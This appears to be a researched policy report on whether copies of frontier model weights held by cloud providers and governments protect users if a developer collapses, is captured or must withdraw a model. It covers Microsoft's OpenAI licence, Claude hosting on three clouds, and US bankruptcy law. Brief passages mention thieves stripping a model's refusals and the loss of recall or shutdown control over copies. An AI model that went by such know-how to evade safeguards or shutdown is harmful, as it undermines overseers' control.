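# Whether Copies of Frontier Model Weights Held by Cloud Companies and Governments Reduce the Risk of Developer Failure

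## What a copy of a model is, and how its developer can fail

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Most people know such a model only as a service. They send a request over the internet, a data centre works out the answer, and someone pays for it. The service runs on a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Developers of the strongest models mostly let the public use the model but not download this file, though they share it with a few other organisations. Cloud companies such as Amazon, which rent out computing power, store copies in their data centres, and some copies of Claude are on classified US government networks. An organisation with a copy on its machines is a *holder* of the model, whether or not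 it may use that copy freely.

Copies held by cloud companies and governments matter most when the developer fails. A developer can run out of money, come under the control of people who would misuse its models, or receive a government order to withdraw a model. A copy held elsewhere might then let hospitals, software firms and ministries keep using a model they rely on. It might also leave a dangerous model running after the developer has tried to shut it down.

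### Cheap to copy, costly to make and to run

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text to improve the model's predictions. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how to protect weights from theft, defines them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI".

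Closed developers rarely disclose how large their models are. The closest public guide to their size is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with published weights, which anyone can download. Its benchmark results at release in July 2026 were close to those of the best closed models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, each stored in about four bits. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about twenty minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit connection.

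Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for over a hundred days. The estimate rests partly on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from its previous model. It also leaves out most of the cost of developing a model, because developers spend heavily on experiments before the final training run. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes only about a tenth of that to the final training runs of released models.

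A copy contains the result of all that spending. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes the conclusion of RAND's researchers that in some cases a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The qualification "some" is justified because serving a model, which means running it to answer requests, also costs money.

Those costs depend on how many people use the model. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes Kimi K3 running on a single Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Most of the model stays on disk, and the machine fetches the parts it needs for each token. The fastest version takes 1.87 seconds per token, so a reply of a thousand tokens, perhaps a page and a half, would take about half an hour. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* lists the commercial service at 32.9 tokens per second, which would produce the same reply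 in about half a minute. One researcher who is willing to wait can therefore use a stolen or leaked copy on modest equipment, but a company that wants to replace a developer's service for its customers needs data centres full of chips. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. The computing figure does not separate training from serving, so it gives only a sense of scale.

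### What a holder needs besides the file

Keeping a model in service requires weights, serving software, chips, any decryption keys, a licence, skilled staff, safeguards and later updates. A holder of the weights may lack several of the others.

An operator most obviously needs software and chips. Moonshot AI recommends specific serving programs for Kimi K3, and Dell lists a machine with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. The operator's staff also need to know details of how the model was trained. Moonshot AI trained K3 with its earlier reasoning included in the conversation, so the operator's software has to send that reasoning back with every new message. For a closed model, the people who know such details best work for the developer.

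If a developer encrypts the weights file, anyone holding a copy also needs the key to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version, "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can deploy the model outside an authorised environment until an oversight body grants a key. Several parties might have to agree to release the key. Model locking is not current practice across the industry, but under it someone could hold a complete copy of a model and still be unable to use it.

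Some safeguards against harmful use are part of a model's weights, and others are outside them. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights keeps that behavior. The copy does not include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, or account monitoring and terms of use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly lists classifiers among the things a developer should protect alongside the weights. Someone who has only the main model's weights can run the model but lacks these other safeguards.

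Updates are easy to forget because a model keeps working without them, but it becomes outdated and newly found flaws remain unfixed. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation dependent on another developer's successive releases may reach a "dead end" when they stop. The organisation can train the existing weights further, but it cannot rebuild the model with a different data mixture or design unless it also has the original materials and training recipes.

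### Five powers that people call "having a copy"

Much of the disagreement over copies comes from using one phrase for five different powers.

- *Storing the weights.* The file lies on the holder's machines, perhaps encrypted, and the holder may be unable to open it.
- *Running the model.* The holder has an unlocked file, the chips, the software and the people to get answers out of it.
- *Having the right to run it.* This comes from a contract or licence and from the law. Anyone can download Kimi K3, yet Willison reports that a company selling access to models, with total revenue above $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. Closed developers can grant narrower rights through what *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls a gated release, in which approved parties receive weights under contract.
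- *Changing the model.* A holder with usable weights can train them on new material or remove the habit of refusing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a government adapting a model with classified data and deploying it without the vendor's involvement. Changes of this kind are cheap next to building a new model, and as *Project Greenhouse* points out they are also far more limited.
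- *Stopping others from running it.* A developer that runs a model on its own machines can cut off a user or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses each of these levers for that copy.

In practice, a party can hold some of these powers without the others. A cloud company may store and run a model while its contract forbids it to alter the weights. A thief can run and change a model with no right to do either. The developer keeps the legal right to forbid use of a copy even after losing the physical means to prevent that use, but then depends on courts or the holder's good faith. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the wider point that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because different parties control the model, the computing power, the applications and their deployment.

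### How a developer can fail

Developer failure covers three quite different events.

*Collapse* means that the developer becomes insolvent or loses the staff or funds it needs to operate. Suppose a company has signed ten-year contracts for computing power, its growth stalls, lenders refuse more money, and its engineers leave for rivals within a month. The model still works, but nobody is left to pay for the chips or respond when a server fails. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, judge frontier developers "commercially fragile" because they depend on continued market confidence, though they think a failing laboratory is more likely to be bought than to vanish. The risk also varies between developers. Anthropic, for example, has about $131 billion on hand by thezvi's count from its share prospectus.

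*Capture* means that someone gains control of the developer, or of a holder, and uses the model for purposes that those rightfully in charge of it would refuse. For example, officials might threaten a company's executives until they agree to let the police use its model against political opponents. Capture is harder to notice than bankruptcy because the service would look the same to ordinary customers and the company's accounts could be in order.

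*Compelled withdrawal* means that a public authority orders the developer to stop offering a model, or leaves it no practical way to continue. A regulator might forbid a company to serve foreigners when the company has no quick way to identify them, so it has to shut out everyone, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The developer is still solvent and staffed, and the weights are intact. Woodward and Rogoyski would not call this a provider failure, since it is a legal obligation that the provider cannot fix. The user's work stops either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because a spare copy that falls under the same order is no use.

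### Continuity against recall

After a developer collapses, users want *continuity*, a model that keeps working without its developer, because they have built products and procedures around it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, warns that withdrawing a model can break the applications that depend on it. It recommends providing a substitute, such as a previous model, especially where safety is at stake.

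Suppose the same model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, such as a reliable way around its refusals that lets amateurs break into power stations. The public may then want a *recall*, which means stopping every copy. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to write contracts that let them restrict a model in extraordinary circumstances. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create an emergency shutdown authority, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by thezvi, who had not yet read the full bill.

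A copy of a model can run without its developer, so it can stay in service if the developer goes bankrupt, but the developer also cannot shut it down itself after discovering a flaw. This conflict between continuity and recall is sharpest when the weights are published. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) states that a developer that releases its weights, or suffers a leak, is in effect "unable to decommission" the systems others build on them. Recall is easier with three known holders under contract because the developer or a regulator knows whom to contact, but all three must still comply.

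Capture complicates this opposition, because the public might want the captured copy stopped and an untouched copy elsewhere kept running. The power to recall copies is also worth capturing, because whoever has it can switch off copies that would compete with their own.

### The two rival claims

People who favour more holders point out that everyone else depends on a few companies. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of American enterprises' use of models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an AI company with a stake in published weights. If only the developer can run a model, one bankruptcy, one coerced chief executive or one official letter can remove it from all its users at once. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that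 the producing state can withdraw in days. A second holder with the chips, staff and legal right to continue would remove that single point of failure. Copying costs almost nothing compared with training, so a spare copy looks cheap. An independent copy would also help against capture, because investigators could compare it with the version in use to look for tampering.

This is an argument for keeping more copies of one model, which is different from using more models. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). A second supplier protects a customer against the loss of the first supplier's model, unless the customer's procedures work only with that model.

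Opponents reply that every holder adds employees, buildings and software through which the weights can escape, and that a thief needs to breach only the least secure holder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that training a model already gives many people access to its weights, and recommends limiting that access to people who need it, for only as long as they need it. Adding holders would instead widen access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft and for other security work, according to a company filing reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). There is also a case for leaving the final say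 with the developer, who usually knows the model's dangers best and, according to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), can respond before a dangerous capability spreads. The same work concedes that this concentrates power in a company that may understand little of how its customers use the model.

Opponents also object that the copies may not protect customers if the developer fails. Amazon and Google carried 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes the two as investors in the company, suppliers of its computing power and direct rivals in AI. They are also subject to the same government as Anthropic. Engineers call a single event that disables several supposedly separate parts a *common cause*. An order from the US government could be one, and so could a financial panic that struck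 the developer and its cloud partners together. On this view, keeping three copies exposes the weights to theft in three places but gives customers protection much closer to that of a single copy.

Both sides agree that copies are easy to make and hard to take back. They disagree about how independent the holders are. That independence depends more on contracts, keys and jurisdictions than on the number of copies.

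## Copies held by cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run closed frontier models in their data centres. Each company's rights over its copies depend mainly on whether it has a licence to the model or only a contract to host it.

A *host* supplies the machines, and sometimes the staff who run the model, so that customers can buy the developer's product. A *licensee* may use the developer's intellectual property for itself, which can include the model's design and code as well as its weights. If a developer and a cloud company fell out, a host would normally have to stop offering the model once the hosting contract ended, while a licensee could keep building the model into its own products until the licence expired, if its terms allowed. Microsoft is a licensee of OpenAI. For Anthropic's Claude, the public documentation describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft only as hosts.

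### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

OpenAI and Microsoft, partners since 2019, signed a new agreement in October 2025 as OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Until then, Microsoft's Azure would also be the only cloud to offer OpenAI's models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

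Microsoft's rights to research IP, which the agreement defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP did not include model architecture (the design of the network), weights, inference code (the software that serves the model), fine-tuning code (the software for training it further), or IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. OpenAI gave no separate end date for them, but Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

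Microsoft therefore had rights to the weights, the code that runs them and the code that adapts them, which is much of what a company needs to serve a model without its developer. It also owns data centres. Once the research rights lapsed, it could still run and modify OpenAI's existing models but would have no right to the methods behind the next one.

Unreleased models are an exception. OpenAI counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, so Microsoft's rights to them would end by 2030 at the latest. A model that OpenAI built but judged too dangerous to sell would seem to fall under this shorter limit. Azure served OpenAI's commercial models, so Microsoft's machines must have stored those, but it is unclear from the October announcement whether Microsoft also had copies of internal ones.

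Microsoft's rights also let it compete with OpenAI. The October terms allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and to use OpenAI's IP to do so. If it used that IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power well above what developers then used to train leading models. A company that only rents out servers has no such right to build on its customer's work.

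In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, along with a deal to distribute some of its products through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI the same day to reassure its customers and investors. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and its Azure service was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, where each request contains everything the model needs to answer it. Any stateless requests that came from a collaboration between OpenAI and Amazon would run on Azure, so Amazon could sell this kind of access to OpenAI's models without needing the weights.

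The IPKat, an intellectual property law blog, objected in March 2026 that the contract tied legal rights to "a technological event determined through a private mechanism with no public accountability". It also concluded that most of Microsoft's rights would expire once the panel verified AGI. According to OpenAI's October account, however, AGI would end Microsoft's exclusivity and research rights, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032.

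The exclusivity ended sooner than that. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical summaries of an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. OpenAI may offer all its products on any cloud, although they will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and regardless of technological progress. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, written for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, Foley (2026) takes this last term to mean that the AGI condition is gone.

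The companies' summary of the April terms does not contain the words "weights", "research" or "AGI". An amendment usually leaves in force whatever it does not change, so Microsoft's licence most likely still covers weights and serving code. This is an inference from the October terms, and only the contract could settle it.

The amendment also allowed more companies to hold copies of OpenAI's weights. Foley points out that OpenAI already had agreements with other cloud companies, including one from the summer of 2025 to run its services on Google's cloud, and that the new terms gave these Microsoft's official approval. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now includes rules for storing traffic to OpenAI models other than the gpt-oss family, whose weights are public, so Amazon's model service must offer some of OpenAI's closed models too. OpenAI gained customers and computing power from these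 deals, and Microsoft reduced its dependence on one partner. Neither company presented the change as a precaution against OpenAI's failure, though it may serve as one.

### Claude on three clouds

Customers can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In some of these services the cloud company runs the model, and in others Anthropic runs it on the cloud company's machines.

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for using models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software and places it in an account that the Bedrock team owns and runs. There is one such account per developer in every AWS region (a cluster of data centres in one area) where Bedrock operates. Developers cannot enter these accounts, so they cannot read customers' prompts or access the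 deployed model.

Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that AWS manages the infrastructure that runs Claude and that Anthropic's staff have no access to it. The weights must therefore be on that infrastructure too. Amy Herzog, the head of security at AWS, advertises Bedrock's "protection for model weights" in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She does not explain how that protection works or how many AWS employees could reach the weights, a number that affects the risk of insider theft.

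Amazon's copies of Claude are also spread over several countries. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions where customers can use Claude on Bedrock. Many of them may forward requests elsewhere, but seven can handle requests on their own. Three of these are in the United States, and the others are near Tokyo, Melbourne and Stockholm, and in Ireland. Each of the seven needs at least one Claude model on site, so a fire or power failure in Virginia would leave other copies intact. But all seven belong to one American company, so they offer much less protection against a decision by Amazon or an order from the US government.

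AWS also sells a second version of Claude, Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, which Anthropic operates while AWS checks customers' identities and bills them. The service runs on AWS machines for customer workspaces created since 18 September 2026, but Anthropic may process requests from older workspaces elsewhere. In its comparison of the two products, AWS also says that Anthropic operates this version, and warns that AWS's standard security audits do not cover it.

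Google Cloud similarly offers two versions of Claude. Google runs the one described in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, where it handles customers' data, sets usage limits and decides when to retire each model. Its retirement dates can differ from Anthropic's. Google's catalogue still includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, marked as deprecated, but neither is on Anthropic's lists for Claude Platform on AWS or for Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic runs the other version, although the computing still takes place on Google's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

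Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its marketplace and toolkit for AI models, and has the smallest role of the three. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options, both operated by Anthropic. Seven models from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines can run on Azure. The Fable and Mythos models run only on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure, even when bought through Microsoft. Microsoft also states that Anthropic operates the Azure service, processes the data and guarantees the level of service.

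"Anthropic infrastructure" can include machines that another company owns. Anthropic's guide to Claude Platform on AWS uses the phrase "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" for a service that runs on Amazon's machines. A customer who buys Claude directly from Anthropic may therefore depend on the same cloud company as a Bedrock customer, without seeing that company's name.

If Anthropic's staff stopped work tomorrow, Amazon and Google could probably keep Bedrock and the Google-managed service answering requests for a while, because they already have people and software running Claude for their own customers. On Azure, Microsoft would have the machines and the stored files, but there is no public record that it has run the model itself. It would first have to learn how, and it would need permission and possibly decryption keys. Microsoft is much better prepared to run OpenAI's models, since its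 licence covered the serving code under the October terms.

### Who can switch a model off

Every cloud company can stop the copies on its own machines, whatever its contract allows, because it controls the electricity, the network and the customer accounts. It cannot stop copies in another company's data centres. The developer can directly stop the copies it operates, such as Claude in Foundry, but it has no access to the machines behind Bedrock and needs AWS to stop the copies there.

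AWS also decides who may use each Claude model on Bedrock. Some models are open to all customers, while Mythos models require verification. Anthropic still has some influence through its agreements with AWS. According to Anthropic, a Bedrock customer can raise its limit to 5 million input tokens per minute "without additional Anthropic approval", so a higher limit presumably requires that approval. Google's power to set retirement dates suggests that it has more freedom over timing, but those dates do not prove that Google could keep a model against Anthropic's wishes.

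Some of Claude's safeguards also depend on this cooperation. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must also agree to let AWS share data with Anthropic before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If Anthropic collapsed, AWS could continue its own checks, but nobody at Anthropic would study the shared data or use it to improve the safeguards.

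AWS and Anthropic work closely together, as Fable 5's return to Bedrock after the June 2026 switch-off shows. AWS reports that its security testers helped Anthropic strengthen the model's protections before AWS offered it again. When those protections detect a risky request, the service sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A Bedrock copy is therefore better protected than the weights alone, because it comes with monitoring, a fallback model and a security team. AWS is describing its own work, so an outside test would be stronger evidence that the protections work.

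The table compares the commercial arrangements on the five powers that people call "having a copy". "Not public" marks points that the companies' announcements and product documentation do not settle.

| Holder and model | Stores the weights | Runs the model | Right to run it | May change it | Can stop others from running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: OpenAI's models | Yes, for models served on Azure | Yes | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | October 2025 terms included weights and fine-tuning code; limits not public | On Azure only |
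| AWS: Claude on Bedrock | Yes | Yes | May serve customers; wider rights not public | Not public | On Bedrock only |
| AWS: Claude Platform on AWS | Yes, at least for newer workspaces | No, Anthropic does | Not public | Not public | Can block sign-in and machines |
| AWS: closed OpenAI models on Bedrock | Yes, by Bedrock's general method | Yes, by the same method | May serve customers; wider rights not public | Not public | On Bedrock only |
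| Google: Claude, Google managed | Yes, since Google runs it | Yes | May serve customers; wider rights not public | Not public | On Google Cloud only; sets retirement dates |
| Google: Claude, Anthropic managed | Yes, since it runs on Google Cloud | No, Anthropic does | Not public | Not public | Can block machines |
| Microsoft: Claude in Foundry, Azure option | Yes, for seven models | No, Anthropic does | Not public | Not public | Can block machines |

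The entries for storage are mostly inferences from where the companies say a model runs. The companies rarely say whether the host can read the weights or who controls any decryption keys.

The column on changes to the model has the most gaps. Bedrock copies developers' training software as well as their serving software, so AWS may well have the technical means to adjust some models. AWS's documentation does not establish that it is allowed to alter Claude for its own purposes. That right would help AWS fix flaws if the developer collapsed, but it would also help anyone who had taken control of AWS.

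### Host, investor, supplier and competitor

The cloud companies also own stakes in the developers whose models they host. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April in a case against the US Department of War, lists Google and Amazon Web Services, as required, as the only publicly held companies that owned 10 per cent or more of Anthropic's stock. The filing does not give the exact size of either stake, and it states that Anthropic has no parent corporation. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger. In October 2025 OpenAI put it at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion.

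One cloud company can easily end up in several roles because a frontier developer needs both money and computing power. The cloud company buys shares in the developer. The developer spends much of its funds renting that company's chips, so its investor is also its main supplier. The cloud company then hosts the finished model and sells it to its own business customers. It also trains its own models, which compete with the developer's, because it would rather not depend on a partner for its most important product.

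Microsoft fits this description closely. It owns part of OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Foley reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Microsoft is also free to build AGI without OpenAI, and it now sells Claude, from OpenAI's closest rival. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, sees this as part of a general move towards several models and several vendors. Amazon is in a similar position. It owns a large share of Anthropic, and in February 2026 it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

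In a crisis, these roles give a holder conflicting interests. If Anthropic could no longer pay for its computing, Amazon as a shareholder would want to keep the company alive, perhaps by giving it more time. As a supplier, it would want to be paid and could cut off Anthropic's access to its chips. As Bedrock's operator, it would want to keep Claude running because its customers have built products on it. As a developer of rival models, it might see a chance to move those customers to its own. Customers would learn more from a contract that obliged Amazon to keep serving Claude for a fixed period than from guessing which interest Amazon would put first.

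OpenAI has agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Claude also runs on all three companies' clouds. A hospital that buys from Anthropic and keeps OpenAI as a backup still depends on a single host if it reaches both models through Amazon's Bedrock. The backup would help if Anthropic went bankrupt, but not if Amazon closed the hospital's account or a court barred Amazon from serving either model.

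## When a developer becomes insolvent or collapses

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. A frontier developer's largest obligations are long contracts for computing power. Most of its customers can stop buying long before those contracts end, so a fall in demand would cut its income while it still owed the payments.

### Long contracts for computing, short ones for customers

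In its share prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over terms that run into 2029 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. Anthropic's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion, according to thezvi. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of defaults under its financing agreements (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

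Anthropic is not close to that point. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but thezvi attributes most of this to accounting, because the company's rising value increased the liability on paper from notes it had promised to convert into stock. Its cash flow for that half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

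OpenAI's position is weaker, though most of the figures come from unnamed people or leaked documents. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook. It puts computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The revenue figure comes from people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. OpenAI has confirmed that it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

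OpenAI is spending that money quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report in The Information, again from unnamed people, that OpenAI would use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If all of the $130 billion is available, that rate would exhaust it in about three years. But the forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion, and OpenAI's forecasts have been unreliable so far. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* shows that its projected cash burn for 2026 rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $25 billion a year later, and the latest figure is almost double that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes an investor presentation, seen by the Financial Times, which suggested that the money OpenAI raised in March 2026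 could run out in 2028.

Neither company looks likely to fail within months, but both depend on continued growth. OpenAI also depends on investors continuing to fund its losses.

### From the filing to the sale

Suppose a US developer stops growing, investors refuse another funding round, and the company misses a $3 billion payment to a cloud provider. It would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises. The alternative is Chapter 7, under which the business closes and a trustee sells its assets.

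No frontier developer has gone through either process. The nearest case is Builder.ai, whose parent company entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, that case mostly concerned alleged fraud and did little to clarify how courts will treat model weights. Forecasts for a frontier developer therefore have to apply general rules to model weights, an asset unfamiliar to courts.

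The filing places everything the company owns, including the weights and the source code, into an *estate*. It also triggers the *automatic stay*, which stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. A cloud provider with $5 billion in unpaid bills and a copy of the weights on its servers could not simply keep the model as payment. It also usually could not end its contract with the developer merely because of the bankruptcy, though it could insist on payment for new services.

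The developer would then choose whether to *assume* each contract, which means keeping it and making up any missed payments, or *reject* it, which leaves the other party with a claim for damages that may recover only part of its loss. A developer that had ordered too many chips could reject its largest computing contract and keep enough capacity to serve its customers, who might notice no change. Bankruptcy can therefore keep a model running, provided that someone lends the company enough to pay its engineers and electricity bills in the meantime. A copy at another company matters most when nobody does, because the service will stop even though the weights are still safe in the estate.

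The developer's assets are then sold, usually under Section 363 of the Code, which lets a court transfer them "free and clear" of many earlier claims. A frontier developer has an advantage here over the many start-ups that adapt someone else's model, because it owns its weights, but it may not own its training data. Baker Donelson notes that data licences often forbid transfer, and that non-exclusive copyright and patent licences generally cannot pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent. A buyer could therefore get a working model without the right to train its successor on the same data.

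The sale might take months, during which the estate has to protect extremely valuable model weights with a shrinking staff. Distressed companies often cut spending on security, and rivals most want to hire the engineers who know where every copy is stored.

### Who keeps a right to the weights

A bankrupt developer might want to reject the licences it has granted so that it can sell the weights to a buyer who wants exclusive rights. Section 365(n) limits its power to do so. Congress added the provision in 1988, after a court let a bankrupt company cut off a business that relied on its technology.

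If the developer rejects a licence to its intellectual property, the licensee can either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the licence and any extensions it is entitled to, according to the legal publisher FindLaw. A licensee that keeps its rights must keep paying royalties. While the developer is still deciding whether to reject the licence, the licensee can ask it in writing to perform the licence and not interfere with the licensee's rights, according to DailyDAC, a publication on distressed companies. The protection also survives a sale in most cases, so a buyer of the weights would usually have to let the licensee keep using them.

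Section 365(n) covers only what the Code defines as intellectual property, which includes patents, copyrights and trade secrets. Companies usually protect weights as trade secrets, and Baker Donelson think that a licence to such weights "likely qualifies". But more copies could undermine the legal right that makes a copy useful, because a trade secret has to be secret. If thieves broke into one holder's data centre and published the weights, a court might decide that they were no longer a trade secret, which would weaken every licensee's claim to Section 365(n).

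Microsoft, as OpenAI's licensee, is the clearest beneficiary. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy and rejected the licence, Section 365(n) would let Microsoft keep using the models. *Satya Nadella says he's ready to 'exploit' the new OpenAI deal* reports that Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI for access, so this would probably cost it little in royalties. But Section 365(n) preserves rights as they stood at the time of the filing, so Microsoft could not use it to make a bankrupt OpenAI fix bugs or deliver a better model the following year.

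AWS is in a weaker position, because the public documents describe it only as a host of Claude. AWS could argue that a contract to copy and run a model must include a licence to do so, but that argument might fail. *A Reminder Of The Limits Of Section 365(n) Protection*, by the law firm Cooley, discusses a case in which a New Hampshire bankruptcy court read Section 365(n) narrowly, and concludes that the section is especially weak when the main purpose of an agreement is something other than licensing technology. The same dispute later reached the Supreme Court as *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), where the Court held that rejection is a breach of contract and does not erase rights already granted. This would help AWS only to the extent that its contract had granted it rights.

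In practice, a bankrupt Anthropic would want the income from Bedrock, so it would have good reason to let AWS keep offering Claude. The legal weakness would matter later, if a buyer wanted to withdraw Claude from Amazon's cloud.

A hospital that pays for Claude by the token has even less protection, because its right to receive a service is worth little once the provider has rejected the contract and laid off its staff. The hospital can claim damages along with the other creditors, but whether it can still use a model the next day depends on AWS, the bankruptcy estate, or a buyer.

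### Who could buy a model, and on what conditions

The obvious buyers are companies that already run the model, such as Amazon and Google for Claude, because their customers would be upset to lose it. Microsoft has less need to buy OpenAI's weights because its licence already lets it use them. The licence would also lower the price anyone else would pay. Rival developers might bid too, although competition authorities could object. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* suggests that some buyers would want the failed company's internal records more than its model, because years of engineers' messages and human feedback are good training material.

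A bankrupt developer's estate could also sell the same weights more than once. Creditors would normally recover more from one exclusive sale, but if no bidder offered enough, a trustee might raise more by licensing copies to several companies. Bankruptcy could therefore leave more companies holding the weights, including some the developer would never have chosen.

A buyer would not automatically inherit the developer's promises about safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes one promise that limits "access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A buyer that had not made this promise could give everyone access without breaking it. Anthropic's governance would not automatically transfer to a buyer either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees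 with no financial interest in the company, which can elect a majority of its directors. The trust has authority over Anthropic as a corporation, so if Amazon bought only the weights, the trustees would have no say over how Amazon used them.

The Bankruptcy Code limits a bankrupt company's ability to sell personal information in violation of its own privacy policy, but it has no equivalent rule for AI safety policies. The privacy rule applied when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and tried to sell its customers' data. The court appointed an ombudsman and eventually approved a sale to a non-profit affiliated with the founder. According to Baker Donelson, the court considered only the formal policy in force on the day of the filing and ignored what the company had said on its website over the years. A judge could still approve a sale of model weights with safety conditions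 if a bidder agreed to them or a government agency pressed for them. But a trustee's job is to recover money for creditors, and each condition makes the weights worth less.

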